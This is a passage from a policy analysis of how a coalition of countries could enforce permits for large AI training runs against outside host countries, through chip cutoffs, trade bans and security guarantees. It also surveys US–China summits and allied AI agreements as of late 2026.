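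If many countries had suitable sites, competition among them would let the developer keep most of that $4.1 billion difference. But the last country outside the group could charge the developer nearly all of it. Each new member therefore makes staying out more profitable for the remaining countries, so the group has to offer them more or threaten them with more as it grows. Heim and colleagues compare this to Ireland, which used low corporate taxes to attract multinational companies.

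Threatening to cut off a country's access to new chips is probably the best way to deter it from hosting developers that were refused a permit elsewhere. Much of Malaysia's roughly $30 billion of data center and cloud investment in 2026 would be worth little without new chips, so the country would lose far more from a cutoff than it could earn from hosting one such developer. The threat would be weaker against a country that had already filled its data centers and planned no more.

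Market access is harder to use. A host country may rent out computing power without selling any AI models, so a ban on its models would cost it nothing. Trager and colleagues' proposed ban also covers other goods made using uncertified AI, which could affect a large exporter of electronics. But customs officers can't tell which model a factory used to design a circuit board, and banning all of the country's exports would hurt members too. Their paper cites research finding that treaties with trade provisions are more likely to work, though governments may add such provisions mainly to treaties they already intend to enforce.

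Members might also hesitate to punish an ally. Trager and colleagues would make enforcement a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with an outsider could lose its own access. This addresses free riding well as long as members stay in the group. But if a market as large as the United States left, others might follow.

Security guarantees could persuade countries that depend on American protection, such as Norway, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states. Scher and colleagues include security among the benefits a coalition could offer, along with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Nobody would believe a threat to abandon an ally over one training run, so guarantees would be more useful as part of a broad agreement negotiated in advance.

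### Where governments stand in December 2026

No government has a compute permit for others to match, and the current talks are about other things. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. They discussed AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing on it (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

The September meeting in Washington achieved slightly more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November. Xi called for safeguards during the visit while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*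 (2026).

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives no details of what these would require. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards mentioned one specific point, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). We know of no commitment from any of the three summits to limit or approve training runs. An incident channel could later carry notices of large runs, but the United States tightened its chip controls on China just before the Shenzhen meeting, which shows how far the two sides are from sharing control over computing.

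American cooperation with allies mostly aims to protect supply chains from China. In mid-November the United States and several partners signed a declaration under an initiative called Pax Silica. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, lists eight partners rather than nine. The working groups could discuss permit conditions on chips, but the declaration doesn't appear to cover what members' own companies train.

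The United Nations University notes that AI frameworks from the United Nations and the G20 group of large economies usually guide governments without legally binding them. Matching permits across countries would therefore probably have to begin with a separate agreement among a few governments.
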